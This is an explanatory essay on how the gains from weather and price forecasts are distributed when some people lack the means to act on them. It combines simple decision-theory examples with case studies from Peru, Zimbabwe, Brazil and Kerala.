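# Who Gains from Better Forecasts When Some People Cannot Act on Them

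## What a forecast is worth and what it takes to use it

A forecast is an estimate of something that has not happened yet, such as next season's rain, the price of maize at harvest, or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Governments and companies pay for better forecasts mostly because they help people make better choices, but not everyone may benefit. A farmer who hears that a drought is likely can switch crops only with the right seed, some cash and a say in how the land is used.

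There are three main views of what happens when some people can act on a forecast and others cannot. One is that the gains go to people who already have money, land or bargaining power. Another is that better public information helps poorer people most, because richer people already had good private sources. The third is that forecasts matter mainly through markets, where they change prices, wages and loan terms and so can help or hurt people who never heard them. All three views depend on how a forecast's value is defined.

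### Accuracy and value

Forecast accuracy is how often, or how closely, a forecast matches what happens. Meteorologists use the word "skill" for accuracy beyond a simple baseline; the US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* gives the 30-year average as a common one. Accuracy and skill can differ greatly. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, includes a made-up year of daily rain forecasts that were right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. It rained on only 105 of those days, so forecasting "no rain" every day, which takes no meteorology, would have been right 71% of the time.

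The value of a forecast is the expected payoff of a person who decides with it, minus the expected payoff of the same person deciding without it. The meteorologist Allan Murphy spent much of his career distinguishing this value from accuracy. His *What is a good forecast?* (1993) treats a forecast's match with events and its benefit to users as different kinds of goodness, and *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes his blunter remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value". In WMO's examples, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but nearly worthless, since nobody expected anything else. A forecast that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on accuracy, but may still be very useful to someone who has to write a public warning.

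Much of the evidence on who gains comes from seasonal forecasts, which predict the coming season's rain or temperature weeks or months ahead. They give odds for the whole season, not for the weather on any particular day. According to Mason's *Why Are Seasonal Forecasts Probabilistic?*, they usually give a probability for each of three categories (above normal, normal and below normal). Forecasters get much of their information from El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific that shifts rainfall across the tropics. WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026) puts the key stretch of the Pacific about 3.8°C above average over those months. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) gives a probability near 100% that El Niño lasts through January–March 2027, and 80% for March–May.

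That high confidence is about an ocean, though, and a farmer needs to know about rain in one district. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) warns in its user guide, *Seasonal Forecasts*, that seasonal forecast skill is generally much lower than short-range skill, even lower outside the tropics, and "vanishingly small" in some regions.

What a person can do with even a good seasonal forecast depends on their means to act, which are the money, land, tools, time, legal freedom or bargaining power they need to choose differently after hearing it. These vary a lot between farmers. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that a farmer with irrigation, drought-tolerant seed or a household wage from outside the farm may be willing to plant before the rains are certain. A family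 that lives entirely off its crops may find a 30% chance of a false start too risky. The researchers conclude that forecasters should send probabilities, because a flat message that the rains are not coming yet cannot suit both households.

In symbols, take a person $i$ who can choose from a set of actions $A_i$, with payoff $u_i$ depending on the action $a$ and the season $\theta$. The value of a forecast $s$ to that person is

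$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{a\in A_i}\mathbb{E}[u_i(a,\theta)\mid s]\Big]-\max_{a\in A_i}\mathbb{E}[u_i(a,\theta)].$$

The left-hand term is the average payoff when the person picks the best action after each forecast. The right-hand term is the payoff from picking one action without seeing the forecast. If $A_i$ contains only one action, the two terms are equal and the forecast is worth zero, however accurate it is.

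### Two farmers

Suppose wet and dry seasons are equally likely. A field of millet pays 100 either way. A field of cotton pays 200 in a wet season and 20 in a dry one. Farmers A and B are alike except that only A can finance cotton.

With no forecast, cotton averages 110, so A plants cotton every year. B plants millet and earns 100.

Now both farmers get the same free forecast, "wet" or "dry", which is right with probability $q$. After "wet", cotton pays $200q + 20(1-q) = 20 + 180q$ on average, and A plants it. After "dry", cotton pays $200(1-q) + 20q = 200 - 180q$, which is less than millet's 100 once $q$ is above 5/9, or about 56%. Above that point A switches to millet after a "dry" forecast. Each forecast comes half the time, so A's average income is

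$$\tfrac{1}{2}(20+180q)+\tfrac{1}{2}(100)=60+90q.$$

When forecast accuracy is below 5/9, A plants cotton whatever the forecast, so an improvement from 50% to 55% is worth nothing to A. B earns 100 throughout.

If B gets a loan that costs 10 whenever B plants cotton, cotton pays B 190 or 10, which averages 100, the same as millet. So the loan alone adds nothing. The forecast alone adds nothing either, because without the loan B has nothing to switch to. With both, at $q = 0.9$, B plants cotton after "wet" and earns $190 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.1 = 172$ on average. After "dry", B plants millet and earns 100. B's overall average is therefore 136.

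| Forecast | A | B, no loan | Gap | B, with loan | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 110 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Right 70% of the time | 123 | 100 | 23 | 118 | 5 |
| Right 90% of the time | 141 | 100 | 41 | 136 | 5 |
| Always right | 150 | 100 | 50 | 145 | 5 |

Without the loan, every improvement in accuracy above 5/9 widens the gap between A and B. With the loan, a forecast that is 90% accurate is worth more to B than to A (36 against 31), because A was already earning 110 by planting cotton without a forecast. The remaining gap of 5 comes entirely from the loan charge, which B pays in half the seasons.

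An evaluator who tested the forecast in a village without credit would find no effect on people like B, and so would one who tested the loan without the forecast. Both measurements would be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that B has no use for forecasts or credit.

The loan alone adds exactly zero because of the numbers chosen here. At a charge of 5, it would raise B's average to 105 without a forecast. A more accurate forecast makes a more expensive loan worth taking. At 70% accuracy, B should borrow after a "wet" forecast only if the charge is below 46, and at 90% only if it is below 82.

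An extra option can raise or lower the value of a forecast. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, asks when an extra option makes information more valuable, whatever the information and whatever the person expected beforehand. His example is a doctor treating an injured hand, who can either do nothing or apply a cast. Adding surgery, which is best only when a displaced fracture is very likely, never makes a diagnosis less valuable. But adding gentle exercise, which works tolerably well across the uncertain middle cases, can make a diagnosis less valuable, because small changes in the odds no longer affect the treatment.

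The same can happen to A. Suppose A learns to grow the two crops together and earns 160 in a wet season and 70 in a dry one. A then averages 115 with no forecast and still 141 with a 90% forecast, so A is richer but the forecast's value falls from 31 to 26. People with no alternative gain nothing from a forecast, but for everyone else, the link between resources and gains depends on which alternatives they have.

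### When a forecast cannot hurt

Neither farmer loses by hearing the forecast, which reflects a general result from the early 1950s by the American statistician David Blackwell on when one source of information is better than another for every possible user. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called an experiment α more informative than an experiment β if, in every decision problem, any expected losses a person can achieve with β are also achievable with α. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a more general proof that this is equivalent to β being α with noise added. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that both conditions are also equivalent to every rational user doing at least as well with α, whatever their goals and prior belief (what they expected before hearing the forecast).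 The 70% forecast in the example is a noisy version of the 90% one, because reversing a random quarter of the 90% forecasts makes them right 70% of the time.

Having no forecast is equivalent to having the noisiest possible version of one, so a single decision-maker who is free to ignore a forecast cannot lose, on average, by receiving it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes a shorter argument from the statistician Leonard Savage: "the person is free to ignore the observation", so anything achievable without it is still achievable with it. The decision-maker can still lose in a particular season. If A plants cotton whenever the forecast gives a 90% chance of a wet season, then one time in ten the season will be dry and A will harvest 20.

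The result holds only if the person knows how far to trust the signal and chooses the best action given that. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more informative data can make things worse when people choose by some other rule. Trusting a bad forecast does damage more directly. If A believes a forecast is 90% accurate when it is really a coin flip, A follows it and earns $60 + 90 \times 0.5 = 105$, which is 5 less than with no forecast.

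Some farmers do take forecasts at face value, and Aitken and colleagues prove that a forecast must meet two conditions to protect them from losing on average. It must be well calibrated, so that events with a stated probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. It must also account for whatever the farmer already knows and assumes the forecaster knows too. Forecasters can easily fail to meet the second condition. In one part of India, the historical record of start dates gives a 9% chance that the monsoon starts in the week after 26 June. If it has not started by 26 June, the chance is 42%. Any farmer looking at a dry field knows that the monsoon has not started, so a forecaster who sent out the 9% figure would replace a decent guess with a worse one. At lead times beyond a week, the AI weather models that the team tested did not, on their own, beat historical estimates that were updated in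 this way. The team therefore blended the two, and in 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent the resulting forecasts to 38 million farmers.

Blackwell's result also holds only if everyone else behaves as before. Wheeler works through a game, due to the economist Martin Osborne, in which another player's behavior changes. The players, here called Ines and Paul, face two equally likely states of the world. Ines can play safe or bet on either state, and Paul can cooperate or opt out. If Paul cooperates, Ines gets 2 for playing safe, 3 for the right bet and 0 for the wrong one, while Paul gets 2 if Ines plays safe and 0 if she bets. If Paul opts out, he gets 1 for certain, and Ines's payoffs shrink by at least half. When neither knows the state, a bet would give Ines only 1.5 on average even if Paul cooperates, so she plays safe, he cooperates, and both get 2. If Ines learns the state and Paul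 knows that she has, he expects her to bet and opts out, leaving her with at most 1.5. Promising to ignore what she knows would not help, because Paul has no reason to believe her.

When people respond to one another, almost any result is possible. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which information helps everybody, only the person who receives it, only the person who does not, or nobody, with both sides worse off. The one exception they find is zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, and even this holds only under certain conditions. Wheeler argues that even a lone decision-maker can have reason to turn down free information if their beliefs are ranges of probability rather than single numbers. This affects who gains from forecasts less than the responses of buyers, lenders and neighbours do.

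### Risk, prices and three different outcomes

The two-farmer example assumes that neither farmer minds risk and that prices do not move. Both assumptions do real work.

Suppose first that A slightly dislikes risk, and still plants cotton at even odds but prefers a certain 100 once the chance of a wet season drops to 46%. A forecast that is right 54% of the time now leads A to plant millet when it predicts a dry season. Average income falls from 110 to 108.6, and the chance of a harvest worth only 20 falls from 50% to 23%. A prefers this, so the forecast has positive value even though it lowers average income. Aitken and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. They recommend checking whether farmers change their decisions, because profits in a single season can easily be misleading.

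Prices matter more for B. Suppose farmers like A all switch to millet after a "dry" forecast, and the extra supply lowers the payment for a field of millet from 100 to 90. B has no loan and plants millet every year, so B's average falls by 5, to 95, because other people received a forecast that B could not use.

That is absolute harm, which means a group ends up worse off than it would have been without the forecast. Discussions of inequality often confuse it with two milder outcomes. One is a wider absolute gap, where the difference between two groups grows in money or another fixed unit. The other is a wider proportional gap, where the ratio between them grows. If A rises from 110 to 141 while B stays at 100, the absolute gap grows from 10 to 41 and the ratio grows from 1.10 to 1.41.

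The absolute and proportional gaps can also move in opposite directions. Suppose A has ten fields, B has one field and the loan, and prices are again fixed. A 90% forecast raises A from 1,100 to 1,410 and B from 100 to 136. The absolute gap grows from 1,000 to 1,274, but the ratio falls from 11 to about 10.4, and nobody is worse off. So a study which finds that large farmers gained more money from a forecast shows that the absolute gap widened, but not that small farmers fell behind proportionally, let alone that the forecast hurt them.

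### Predictions about people

In the examples so far, the forecast goes to the person who decides. A prediction about a person is a forecast of their behaviour that someone else uses to decide how to treat them. For example, a lender uses a credit score to predict whether a borrower will repay. Blackwell's result may still hold for the lender, who is free to ignore the score, but the borrower can't choose to ignore it.

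Suppose two farmers in B's position both have the loan at a charge of 10 and the 90% rain forecast, so each averages 136. Their lender then gets a better prediction of who will repay, cuts the charge to 5 for one farmer and refuses the other. The first farmer now averages 138.5 and the second 100. The refused farmer loses 36 even if the prediction is entirely correct. But if the lender had been refusing both farmers because it could not tell them apart, the same prediction would raise one farmer's average by 38.5 and leave the other's unchanged. So the effect of a more accurate prediction on the farmers depends on how the lender was treating them before.

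In this example, the value of the rain forecast also depends on the lender's prediction, because only a farmer with the loan can use the forecast. People other than the farmer can use a rain forecast too. If an insurer uses it to set the price of drought cover, it affects the farmer even if the farmer ignores it, as a credit score does.

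## The view that forecasts favour people who already have means

People who hold the first view accept that forecasts can be valuable, but object to the assumption that publishing one benefits society as a whole. In *Effective & Equitable Dissemination of Seasonal-to-Interannual Climate Forecasts*, Broad, Pfaff and Glantz (2002) argue that anyone who releases a forecast should first decide whose welfare counts. The possible groups include labour, industry, consumers, people in different regions and future generations. They first raised the question in 1999, soon after the El Niño of 1997–98.

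Lemos and Dilling (2007), in *Equity in forecasting climate*, reviewed a decade of work on seasonal forecasts and gave three reasons to doubt that they help the poor. Poor people often lack the means to respond, so they gain nothing and may be harmed. They also have trouble getting and understanding forecasts. And a government that devotes money, staff and political effort to forecasting may have less left for measures that would protect poor people better. Lemos and Dilling concluded that forecasts are unlikely to help those most in need unless someone deliberately counteracts existing inequalities.

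Small farmers may also need forecasts less. In a briefing for the Overseas Development Institute, Roger Blench points out that farmers in West Africa often plant two or three times as the rains begin, with a different mix of seed each time (ODI, 1999). Like the farmer in the earlier example who grows millet and cotton together, they have already protected themselves against not knowing how the season will turn out. A large farm commits to a plan and pays more to change it once the season has started. Blench therefore argues that an accurate forecast is worth proportionately more to a large farm, which also has the cash to survive years when the forecast is wrong.

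### The Peruvian fishery in 1997–98

Peru's anchovies thrive in cool water near the coast, and companies turn them into fishmeal for export. When El Niño warms the water, the fish move and their numbers fall.

Orlove, Taddei and colleagues report in *Environmental Citizenship in Latin America* that scientists at Peru's marine institute, IMARPE, learned early in 1997 from the websites of international climate agencies that conditions were right for a strong El Niño. A major source was NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, which published in English. So the first Peruvians to get the forecast, including President Alberto Fujimori's advisers, had internet access and enough English and training to interpret the data. Most other people had to rely on the national media, which later covered the event heavily.

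By April the sea had warmed, but the fleet was still landing large catches. *The Application of Seasonal to Interannual Climate Forecasts Based on El Niño* (Orlove and Tosteson, 1999) reports that boats went after the anchovies that had crowded into the remaining pools of cool water close to shore. Fishing companies could do this because they had boats and crews that could move within days. It's less clear that they needed a forecast. Orlove and Tosteson note that a fleet can respond to current measurements of the sea, whereas a farmer has to choose a crop months ahead. From their account, I think knowing where the water was cool that week mattered more than any prediction about the season.

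The forecast mattered more to the regulators. IMARPE expected further warming, so the government began the August closed season several weeks early and set no end date. Fishing companies lobbied to reopen, and INPESCA, an industry-funded research institute, predicted a much milder El Niño. Orlove and Tosteson call its evidence scanty and its reading of the NOAA data implausible. The fisheries ministry reopened the fishery in late October with a limit of 1.5 million tons, whereas catches had exceeded 7 million tons in every year from 1993 to 1996. It closed the fishery again in January, before the fleet had reached the limit. The companies had enough bargaining power to contest the forecast, but not enough to get a normal season.

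Less is known about the workers. Lemos and Dilling, citing Broad and colleagues, report that the prospect of a weak season gave companies a reason to lay workers off early. That would be absolute harm, but the forecast would have caused only part of the lost income. Suppose a fishmeal plant would have shut in August anyway, and the forecast led its owner to dismiss the workers in June. They lost two months' wages because of the forecast and the rest because of El Niño. Workers who heard the same forecast could also have looked for other jobs sooner, if there were any. Measuring the net loss would require comparing companies that acted on the forecast with similar ones that did not, which is impossible in a case study of one fishery in one season.

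Peru's large companies and small-scale fishers are again in very different positions in the 2026 El Niño. The country's official El Niño commission warned of it in February. Dialogue Earth's *Fishers live in fear as looming El Niño and fuel crisis* describes how little small-scale fishers could do in response. As the sea warms, fish such as anchovies move closer to shore, where the law bars catching them, or deeper, where fishing costs more. War in the Gulf had also pushed up the price of fuel, from 14 soles a gallon to between 21 and 25.

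The large companies have more financial flexibility. SeafoodSource's *Peruvian fishing companies banking on better financial preparation to weather impact* (2026) reports that the government cancelled the main anchovy season in August, when 471,000 of the permitted 1.9 million tons had been caught. One company, Exalmar, has a loan on which it pays only interest for the first year. But the industry had extra cash because of good results in 2024 and 2025, and was cautious because of heavy losses in 2023. Large companies would be better able to survive this El Niño even if nobody had forecast it.

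### Planting in Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe's farmers also had very unequal means. In the late 1990s, according to Orlove and Tosteson, about 4,500 commercial farmers, mostly of European origin, worked large farms in the wetter, more fertile regions. Most smallholders lived in communal areas, on the driest and poorest land, and grew maize mainly to eat.

In September 1997, forecasters from across southern Africa agreed on an outlook for the coming season. An account published by Tudor Rose gives the odds for Zimbabwe's main rains, from January to March, as 50% below normal, 35% near normal and 15% above. Normal or better rain was as likely as below-normal rain, but the media wrote of the "mother of all El Niños" and of catastrophic crop failures.

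Commercial farmers planted early, switched to drought-tolerant crops and stored fodder, and had fairly minor losses. Communal farmers planted 20–30% less land than usual, and their yields fell by about 40%. Rainfall for the whole season was 70–75% of average, though Tudor Rose describes the summer rains as near normal. Many communal farmers blamed the forecast for the harvest they had given up, although some who followed the official advice to plant early did reasonably well.

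If the yield figure is per hectare, communal farmers harvested between 42% and 48% of the usual amount. Planting all their land at the same yield would have given them 60%. The difference is a rough estimate of the harvest they lost by leaving land unplanted, but the forecast was only one reason they did so. FAO's *ZIMBABWE* (11 February), a 1998 crop bulletin from the UN food agency, attributes the fall in planting to late rains as well as repeated drought warnings. Orlove and Tosteson add that credit was scarcer because banks worried that farmers would not be able to repay. When banks acted on the forecast, even farmers who ignored it could find it harder to borrow.

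### Seed and credit in Ceará

In Ceará, a dry state in north-east Brazil, public programmes gave the state weather agency, FUNCEME, direct influence over what small farmers could do. The Bank of Brazil released farm loans only once FUNCEME had confirmed the rainy season. A state seed programme, Hora de Plantar ("Time to Plant"), offered small farmers improved seed for up to two hectares each at half the market price, but officials decided when to hand it out. *The social and policy implications of seasonal forecasting*, by Lemos, Nelson and colleagues, examines both programmes through interviews and a 1998 survey of 484 families.

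In 1997 FUNCEME forecast below-average, irregular rain. The government had promised to distribute all the seed by 18 January. Rain fell in many places in January, but FUNCEME treated it as a pre-season anomaly, and officials began distribution only towards the end of February. Some districts got their seed in April, when the planting season was essentially over. Farmers with their own seed had already planted. Those who could neither save nor buy seed had waited for the government's, and by the time it came the rains had stopped. One farmer told the researchers that planting at least offered a chance, even if the crop was lost.

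However, the seasonal forecast may not have caused most of this delay. Officials released seed to a district when a computer model showed that its soil held enough moisture for crops to survive at least 11 days without rain. The model used measured rainfall, not the seasonal forecast. FUNCEME's technicians said they could lower the 11-day requirement when the forecast was poor, which would have released seed sooner. The public blamed the forecast anyway, and Lemos and colleagues suggest that this suited the agriculture officials who ran the programme.

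Whether the late seed counts as absolute harm depends on what it is compared with. Farmers who waited were worse off than if the state had delivered on the promised date. They were worse off than with no programme only if they would otherwise have found seed elsewhere.

The forecast itself seems to have made little difference to most farmers in Ceará. Lemos and colleagues put 60% of the families in their most vulnerable category, and found that most farmers had few ways to respond even to an accurate drought warning. Large ranchers could perhaps move cattle to wetter states, and farmers with irrigation could switch crops to profit from expected shortages. The poor did not gain and the gap widened, but there is no evidence that the forecast made anyone poorer. The case also counts against lack of access as the main explanation, since virtually every family followed FUNCEME's forecasts on television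 or radio.

### How good is the evidence on bank credit?

The claim that banks refused credit is one of the most serious in this literature, and reviews have repeated it for both Zimbabwe and Ceará. The evidence that banks across Zimbabwe did this is weak. The earliest version of the claim about Zimbabwe appears to be a single sentence in Orlove and Tosteson's paper of October 1999. They name no bank, give no number of loans and cite no source for it. They also warn that the way Zimbabwe reports farm statistics makes it hard to tell exactly how farmers responded. Tudor Rose's account mentions subsistence farmers who could not get credit, but it also gives no figures.

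The evidence from Ceará is better. Lemos and colleagues did long fieldwork there and describe a standing practice at a named bank. The state government later cut the link between the forecast and the seed and credit programmes, which suggests that officials thought the link was real. But the researchers do not say how many farmers lost loans because of the practice, and their summary presents the link partly as something many farmers believed.

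The two accounts are not fully independent either. Orlove and Tosteson relied on Lemos for part of their chapter on Brazil, and Lemos later co-wrote the 2007 review.

Banks plausibly lend less when they expect a drought. In Peru, the agriculture ministry passed its advice based on seasonal forecasts to banks as well as growers. But lending can also fall without a forecast. In Ethiopia in 1998, many farmers could not get new loans because a failed harvest had left them unable to repay the old ones. Being refused a loan does not always hurt a farmer either, since one who borrows for seed and then loses the crop still owes the money. Loan records could help separate these effects, and economists have since matched such records to El Niño forecasts in Peru.

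Enthusiasts for forecasting have repeated weak claims too. In a widely cited account, Golnaraghi and Kaul (1995) credited FUNCEME's forecast with saving much of Ceará's 1992 harvest. They put grain output at 80% of average that year, against 15% in the drought of 1987, when there was no forecast. Lemos and colleagues checked the official data and found 61% for 1992 and 36% for 1987. The 1992 harvest was still better, but by 25 percentage points instead of 65, and 1987 had also been drier.

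### Well-resourced farmers in Australia and Argentina

Farmers in Queensland, Australia, had much better tools. Orlove and Tosteson describe software from the state's primary industries department that let farmers forecast rainfall for their own farms and explore which cropping and grazing plans suited them. The department and its partners also provided training, and farmers used the forecasts to plan crops and livestock.

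In Argentina, about 1,900 farmers belong to AACREA, an association whose fees depend on how much land a member cultivates. Members meet in groups of seven to twelve with a technical adviser, who helps them turn a forecast into expected yields and profits, and then into a plan for the farm. Most members have finished secondary school and spent at least some years at university. Orlove and colleagues say that farmers' trust in these advisers is why AACREA has been so successful at delivering forecasts, but add that using climate information is not yet routine.

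These cases show that farmers with money, education and advisers can use forecasts, but not how much they earned by doing so. Neither account compares them with similar farmers who had no forecast. Orlove and Tosteson acknowledge that data on what people did differently were limited in all five countries they studied, including Australia. Similarly, the US National Academies wrote in 1999 that nobody fully knew how people had responded to predictions of the then latest El Niño, or how much those who responded had gained.

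### Did forecasting displace better remedies?

Lemos and Dilling's argument about diverted money is the hardest to test, because it depends on what a government would have done instead. Lemos and colleagues show that families in Ceará had other protections against drought, the two most common being retirement pensions and money from children who had moved away. They also argue that the state's leaders favoured technical fixes over redistribution because redistribution would have threatened powerful people in the countryside.

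If that is right, abandoning forecasts would probably not have led to land reform. Forecasts could still have done some damage by letting politicians look active, which would have reduced the pressure for more ambitious measures. But the clearest example of what forecasting replaced in Ceará is FUNCEME's own cloud-seeding flights. These had almost no documented success, and politicians liked to request them over their strongholds around election time.

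## The view that better information narrows the gap

Peru's experience in 1997 can also support the view that better information narrows the gap. The well-connected Peruvians who first heard of the coming El Niño would have found out without the broadcasts, but the broadcasts mattered to everyone else. People who hold this view think this is usually the case, because the wealthy already buy or collect good information and a free public forecast adds most for those who had none.

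Once a weather service has produced a forecast, sharing it with one more person also costs almost nothing, whereas an extra hectare of land has to come from somebody else. Burrell and Oreglia (2015), in *The Myth of Market Price Information*, criticise this reasoning but explain that it appealed to aid agencies because it promised to raise poor people's incomes without redistribution. They quote a 2012 World Bank report that said farmers without mobile phones often had to rely on traders to learn what their crops would fetch. A farmer in that position is bargaining with the person who told them the price. The economists Stefania Albanesi and Domonkos Vamossy similarly argue that better credit scores would help young and low-income borrowers, whose repayment existing scores predict poorly.

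### A private forecast and a public one

In this version of the example, both farmers can finance cotton. A has a private forecast that is right 90% of the time, and earns 141. B has no forecast, plants cotton every year and earns 110. A weather service then broadcasts a free forecast of the same accuracy. B starts planting millet after a "dry" forecast and also earns 141, which closes the gap of 31 without reducing A's earnings.

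If the broadcast repeats A's private forecast, A gains nothing either. If the two forecasts make independent errors, A can raise its average slightly, to 141.9, by planting millet only when both predict a dry season. The broadcast is then worth 31 to B and 0.9 to A.

A less accurate broadcast still helps B. If it is right 70% of the time, A will ignore it, because A's own forecast is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree.

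| Public forecast | A | B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 141 | 110 | 31 |
| Right 70% of the time | 141 | 123 | 18 |
| Right 90%, same as A's | 141 | 141 | 0 |
| Right 90%, errors independent of A's | 141.9 | 141 | 0.9 |

A may have been paying for the private forecast and can now cancel it. But A would never have paid more than the 31 it was worth, so if the forecasts are identical, A's saving cannot exceed B's gain.

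The argument holds only if B has the means to act. The broadcast cuts the gap to 5 if B has the earlier loan, but leaves it at 41 if B cannot finance cotton. Researchers have tested this premise in the Indian state of Telangana by giving farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive.

The view also depends on A having information that B lacks. This seems true across countries. *Global disparity in the supply of commercial weather and climate information services* compares yearly spending on these services in more than 180 countries and finds major imbalances between regions and between richer and poorer countries. Countries facing greater weather risk do not spend more per person. Within countries, it varies. Queensland's farmers had their own forecasting software, but poor families in Ceará already followed the state's forecasts, so they would have learned little from another broadcast.

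### Fish prices in Kerala

The best-known evidence that information can help poorer producers comes from sardine fishing in Kerala, in south India. It concerns current prices rather than seasonal forecasts, but the problem is similar because a fisher at sea has to choose where to land before knowing what the catch will sell for.

In *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) gives prices at fifteen beaches shortly before 8 a.m. on 14 January 1997. At Badagara, eleven boats had found no buyers and were dumping their fish in the sea. At the two neighbouring beaches, both within 15 kilometres, sardines sold for almost 10 rupees a kilogram, and 27 buyers were about to leave without enough fish. An average boat carried 381 kilograms that day, and fuel for a 15-kilometre trip cost about 205 rupees, so a boat that landed at Badagara gave up as much as 3,400 rupees, or about $94 at the time.

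Mobile phones arrived along this coast in stages, starting with the largest city, and the signal reached 20–25 kilometres out to sea. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units every week from September 1996, a few months before the first service opened, until May 2001. He could therefore compare each stretch of coast with others where phones had not yet arrived or had been available for some time.

| Area and start of service | Fishers selling away from home | Price variation between beaches | Fishers with unsold catch |
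| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kozhikode, January 1997 | 0% → 34% | 68% → 14% | 8% → 0% |
| Kannur, July 1998 | 0% → 36% | 55% → 12% | 4% → 0% |
| Kasaragod, May 2000 | 0% → 30% | 54% → 14% | 6% → 0% |

The figures are averages for the periods just before and after service began. Price variation is the standard deviation of prices across an area's five beaches, as a share of the average price.

It would be a strange coincidence if the other changes under way in Kerala had transformed each area just as its phones arrived. Jensen also found no change in how much fish the boats caught. Before phones, the price difference between two beaches in the same area exceeded the fuel cost of travelling between them in 54–60% of comparisons. After phones arrived, that share fell to 3–8%.

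Fishers' profits rose by an average of 133 rupees a day, or 8–9%, because boats no longer threw any fish away and so sold 23 kilograms more a day. This more than offset a fall of about 5% in the average price of fish sold. Daily revenue rose by 205 rupees and costs, including phone bills, by 72.

Consumers also gained a little. The shop price of sardines fell by almost 4%. Jensen values the overall benefit at 0.14 rupees per person per day, or about 4 rupees a month for people whose monthly spending was 678 rupees. Some probably lost because they could no longer wait for a glut to buy very cheap fish.

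### Did the gap between fishers narrow?

Phones cost as much as $100 at first, and mostly the largest boats had them. Boats with phones gained 184 rupees a day, while boats without them gained 97. The boats without phones benefited because other boats now took their fish elsewhere when the local catch was large, which left more buyers on the beach.

These averages imply that the absolute gap widened by 87 rupees a day. The estimates are imprecise, though, with standard errors of 90 and 47 rupees, so the true gains could have been about equal. Jensen does not report what each group earned beforehand, so it's unclear whether the smaller boats gained more in proportion to their income.

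Price information was worth more to owners of large boats because they had more fish to sell, not because they knew more. Suppose the next beach pays 2 rupees more per kilogram. A boat with 381 kilograms can earn an extra 762 rupees by going there, well above the 205 rupees for fuel. A boat with 100 kilograms can earn only an extra 200 rupees, so it should stay where it is unless its engine uses less fuel.

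The Kerala case is strong evidence that information can help poorer producers, including those who never receive it directly, but much weaker evidence that public information removes a private advantage. Before phones arrived, large boats did not know the prices at other beaches either, so they had no such advantage to lose. Phones gave new information to fishers who paid for it, and the better-off bought it first. The two-farmer argument concerns a different case, in which the better-off already have the information and everyone else then gets it free.

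### Why these fishers could act

A fisher with a phone could land the catch at another port. Boats had engines, the beaches were close together, and the fishers in Jensen's study said that nobody restricted where they sold. As well as checking prices, they called buyers in several markets and agreed a sale while still at sea. Both sides usually kept to the agreement because they cared about their reputations.

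Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell went back to northern Kerala in 2012 to find out where this freedom had come from. In *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015), they accept Jensen's finding that phones made the markets more efficient. But they point out that financiers used to lend to boat owners and then take the catch at whatever price the financiers chose. From the 1980s, fishers' cooperatives offered other loans and hired auctioneers to sell the fish for the best price. Migrants to the Middle East also sent or brought home money, some of which went into boats. Srinivasan and Burrell conclude that the gains Jensen measured required both the phones and these earlier changes.

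They do not measure profits or compare beaches with and without cooperatives, so they cannot say how much of the gain depended on the cooperatives. Their account of credit in 2012 is more informative. The largest sardine boats, which cost 6 to 7.5 million rupees with their gear, had several investors. Owners chose investors from different ports so that they would know an auctioneer wherever they landed. Smaller boats using gillnets usually had one investor, who auctioned their fish at the home port. One gillnet owner had sold at other ports only five or six times in the past year, and only because his crew had been fishing nearby.

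By then phones cost as little as 700 rupees, and no boat went to sea without one. The gap in access to information had closed, but crews of large boats still used prices to choose a port much more than crews of small boats did.

Srinivasan and Burrell also heard that some lenders required fishers to sell them their catch, and that buyers sometimes colluded to lower prices. This contradicts what fishers told Jensen, but Srinivasan and Burrell did their interviews eleven years after his survey ended, so both accounts may be accurate for their time.

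### How far does Kerala generalise?

Jensen expected the largest gains elsewhere to come from other goods that spoil quickly, such as milk, eggs and vegetables, but warned that bad roads could prevent these gains. His critics think even this is too optimistic.

*A Critique of the Claims About Mobile Phones and Kerala Fisherman* (Steyn, 2016) draws on visits to fourteen landing sites in 2014 and conversations with more than 100 people. Steyn found no sign that fishers moved between ports for a better price. Lenders expected boats to come home, and many fishers relied on subsidised fuel that they could get only where they had registered their boats. Crews who had worked all night also wanted to go home and sleep. If these constraints are common, fishers gain little from knowing the price at the next port.

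Steyn's criticism of the original study is less convincing. He says that Jensen found fishers selling elsewhere at only five of the state's more than 200 landing sites. But that count covers only the period when one area had phones, and fishers in the other two areas also began selling elsewhere once they got service. Steyn also suggests that fishers might have bought phones because they were already getting richer. Rising incomes would not easily explain why price differences collapsed within weeks of the first phone launch, and again after each of the next two.

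Jensen's paper already contains a possible answer to the evidence from 2014. He reported that better roads had since made it cheaper, in many cases, to move fish by land, so traders were doing more to even out prices and fishers were doing less. Even if Steyn is right that fishers rarely changed ports in 2014, this may not cast much doubt on Jensen's account of what happened between 1997 and 2001.

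Fieldwork in Uganda and China gives a better reason to doubt that Kerala is typical. Burrell and Oreglia report that most fishers on Lake Victoria who had a boat or nets were in debt to middlemen and had to sell only to them. Crew members on a wage had no say in the sale, and one said his boss would have him jailed if he was caught asking about prices. Information about a better price elsewhere was of almost no use to these fishers, because their debt or job kept them from selling there.

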